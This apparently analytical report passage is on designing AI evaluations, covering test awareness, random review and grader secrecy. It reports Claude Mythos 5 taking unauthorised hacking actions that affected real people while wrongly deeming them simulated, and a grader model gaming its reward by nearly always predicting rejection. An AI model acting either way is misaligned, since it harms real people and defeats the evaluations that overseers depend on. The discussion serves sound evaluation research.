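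The figure does show that designers can't assume the possibility won't occur to the model. An evaluation that is informative only if the model takes the scene for granted would have failed in nearly every run. An evaluation that works as long as the model is unsure may still be sound, because a model that might be dealing with real people has a reason to behave well.

Making the scene more realistic helps less than one might expect, because the choice of scene is a clue that it is a test. Suppose a developer tests whether an agent will misuse an unlocked payroll account, and runs the scene 1,000 times. Over the same period the agent does 10 million real tasks, and the situation arises naturally in 10 of them. Of the 1,010 times the agent finds an unlocked payroll account, 99 per cent are tests, even if every detail of the staged version is perfect. Alignment tests concentrate on rare temptations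 for good reason, but a model that knows how rare they are can infer that it is probably being tested. The hidden data is therefore partly available to the model, and better reasoning extracts more of it.

A model can also wrongly conclude that the people its actions affect are simulated. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. In the original incident the model was in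 a test but the people were real, so recognising the test would not have told it whether its actions affected real people.

The model's stated belief doesn't fully explain its behaviour either. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model has that suspicion. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. Settling this would require changing what the model believes about the situation while keeping everything else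 the same. cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often its models recognise tests but gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that recognition changes their behaviour.

Random review of real work avoids part of the problem. If a developer randomly chooses which tasks to examine after the model has finished them, nothing distinguishes the tests from other tasks while the model is working, so even a cleverer model can't detect them. But this only shows how the model behaves in situations that actually arise. An unlocked payroll account might turn up once in a million real tasks, and a model that misused it could take real money.

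### What the strongest designs cost

Later outcomes and randomly chosen human review offer the most durable protection in the table, but both are poor sources of everyday training data. If a training run had 1,000 updates and each had to wait a month for its outcomes, the run would take 83 years. A developer could instead collect the outcomes in one large batch, but the later updates would then rely on verdicts about responses the model no longer gives. A long wait is awkward even for a final evaluation. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so an outcome that took eight months to arrive would often describe a model its developer had already replaced.

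Human review is quicker but requires a lot of labor. One check of one benchmark required 1,430 reviews, because five engineers looked at each of 286 tasks. If a training run produces 500,000 responses and people review a random tenth of them for half an hour each, that takes 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI describes grading by experts on privately written tasks as "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

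A grader that reveals little about its judgments also gives a model little to learn from. Deng and colleagues at first rewarded their model only for predicting the right verdict. Since 85 per cent of its training programs were faulty, it could do well by nearly always predicting a rejection. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent, and it almost stopped running tests. They fixed this by giving most of the reward for an input that actually broke the program. Explanations also helped in a later experiment. On the hardest competition problems, GPT-OSS-120B's best revision averaged 39.1 points out of 100 when it received a predicted verdict and a diagnosis of the fault, compared with 35.5 when it received the official verdict and score, although the two methods used different amounts of computation. The results on learning from intermediate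 steps suggest that the same explanations would help an imitator. A developer might therefore explain verdicts freely during training and keep a separate grader that gives no explanations for evaluation.

Secrecy also makes a grader's mistakes harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI's reviewers had to read the tests and reference solutions in SWE-Bench Pro to discover that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken, and OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. The tasks were public. If a company had kept them confidential and published only its scores, no outsider could have checked them. An organiser can reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers inspect the questions in confidence, or by publishing each batch after its last use. Random selection largely avoids the problem, since the developer can publish the rules and the review rate in advance, and the random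 draws as soon as the grading is done.
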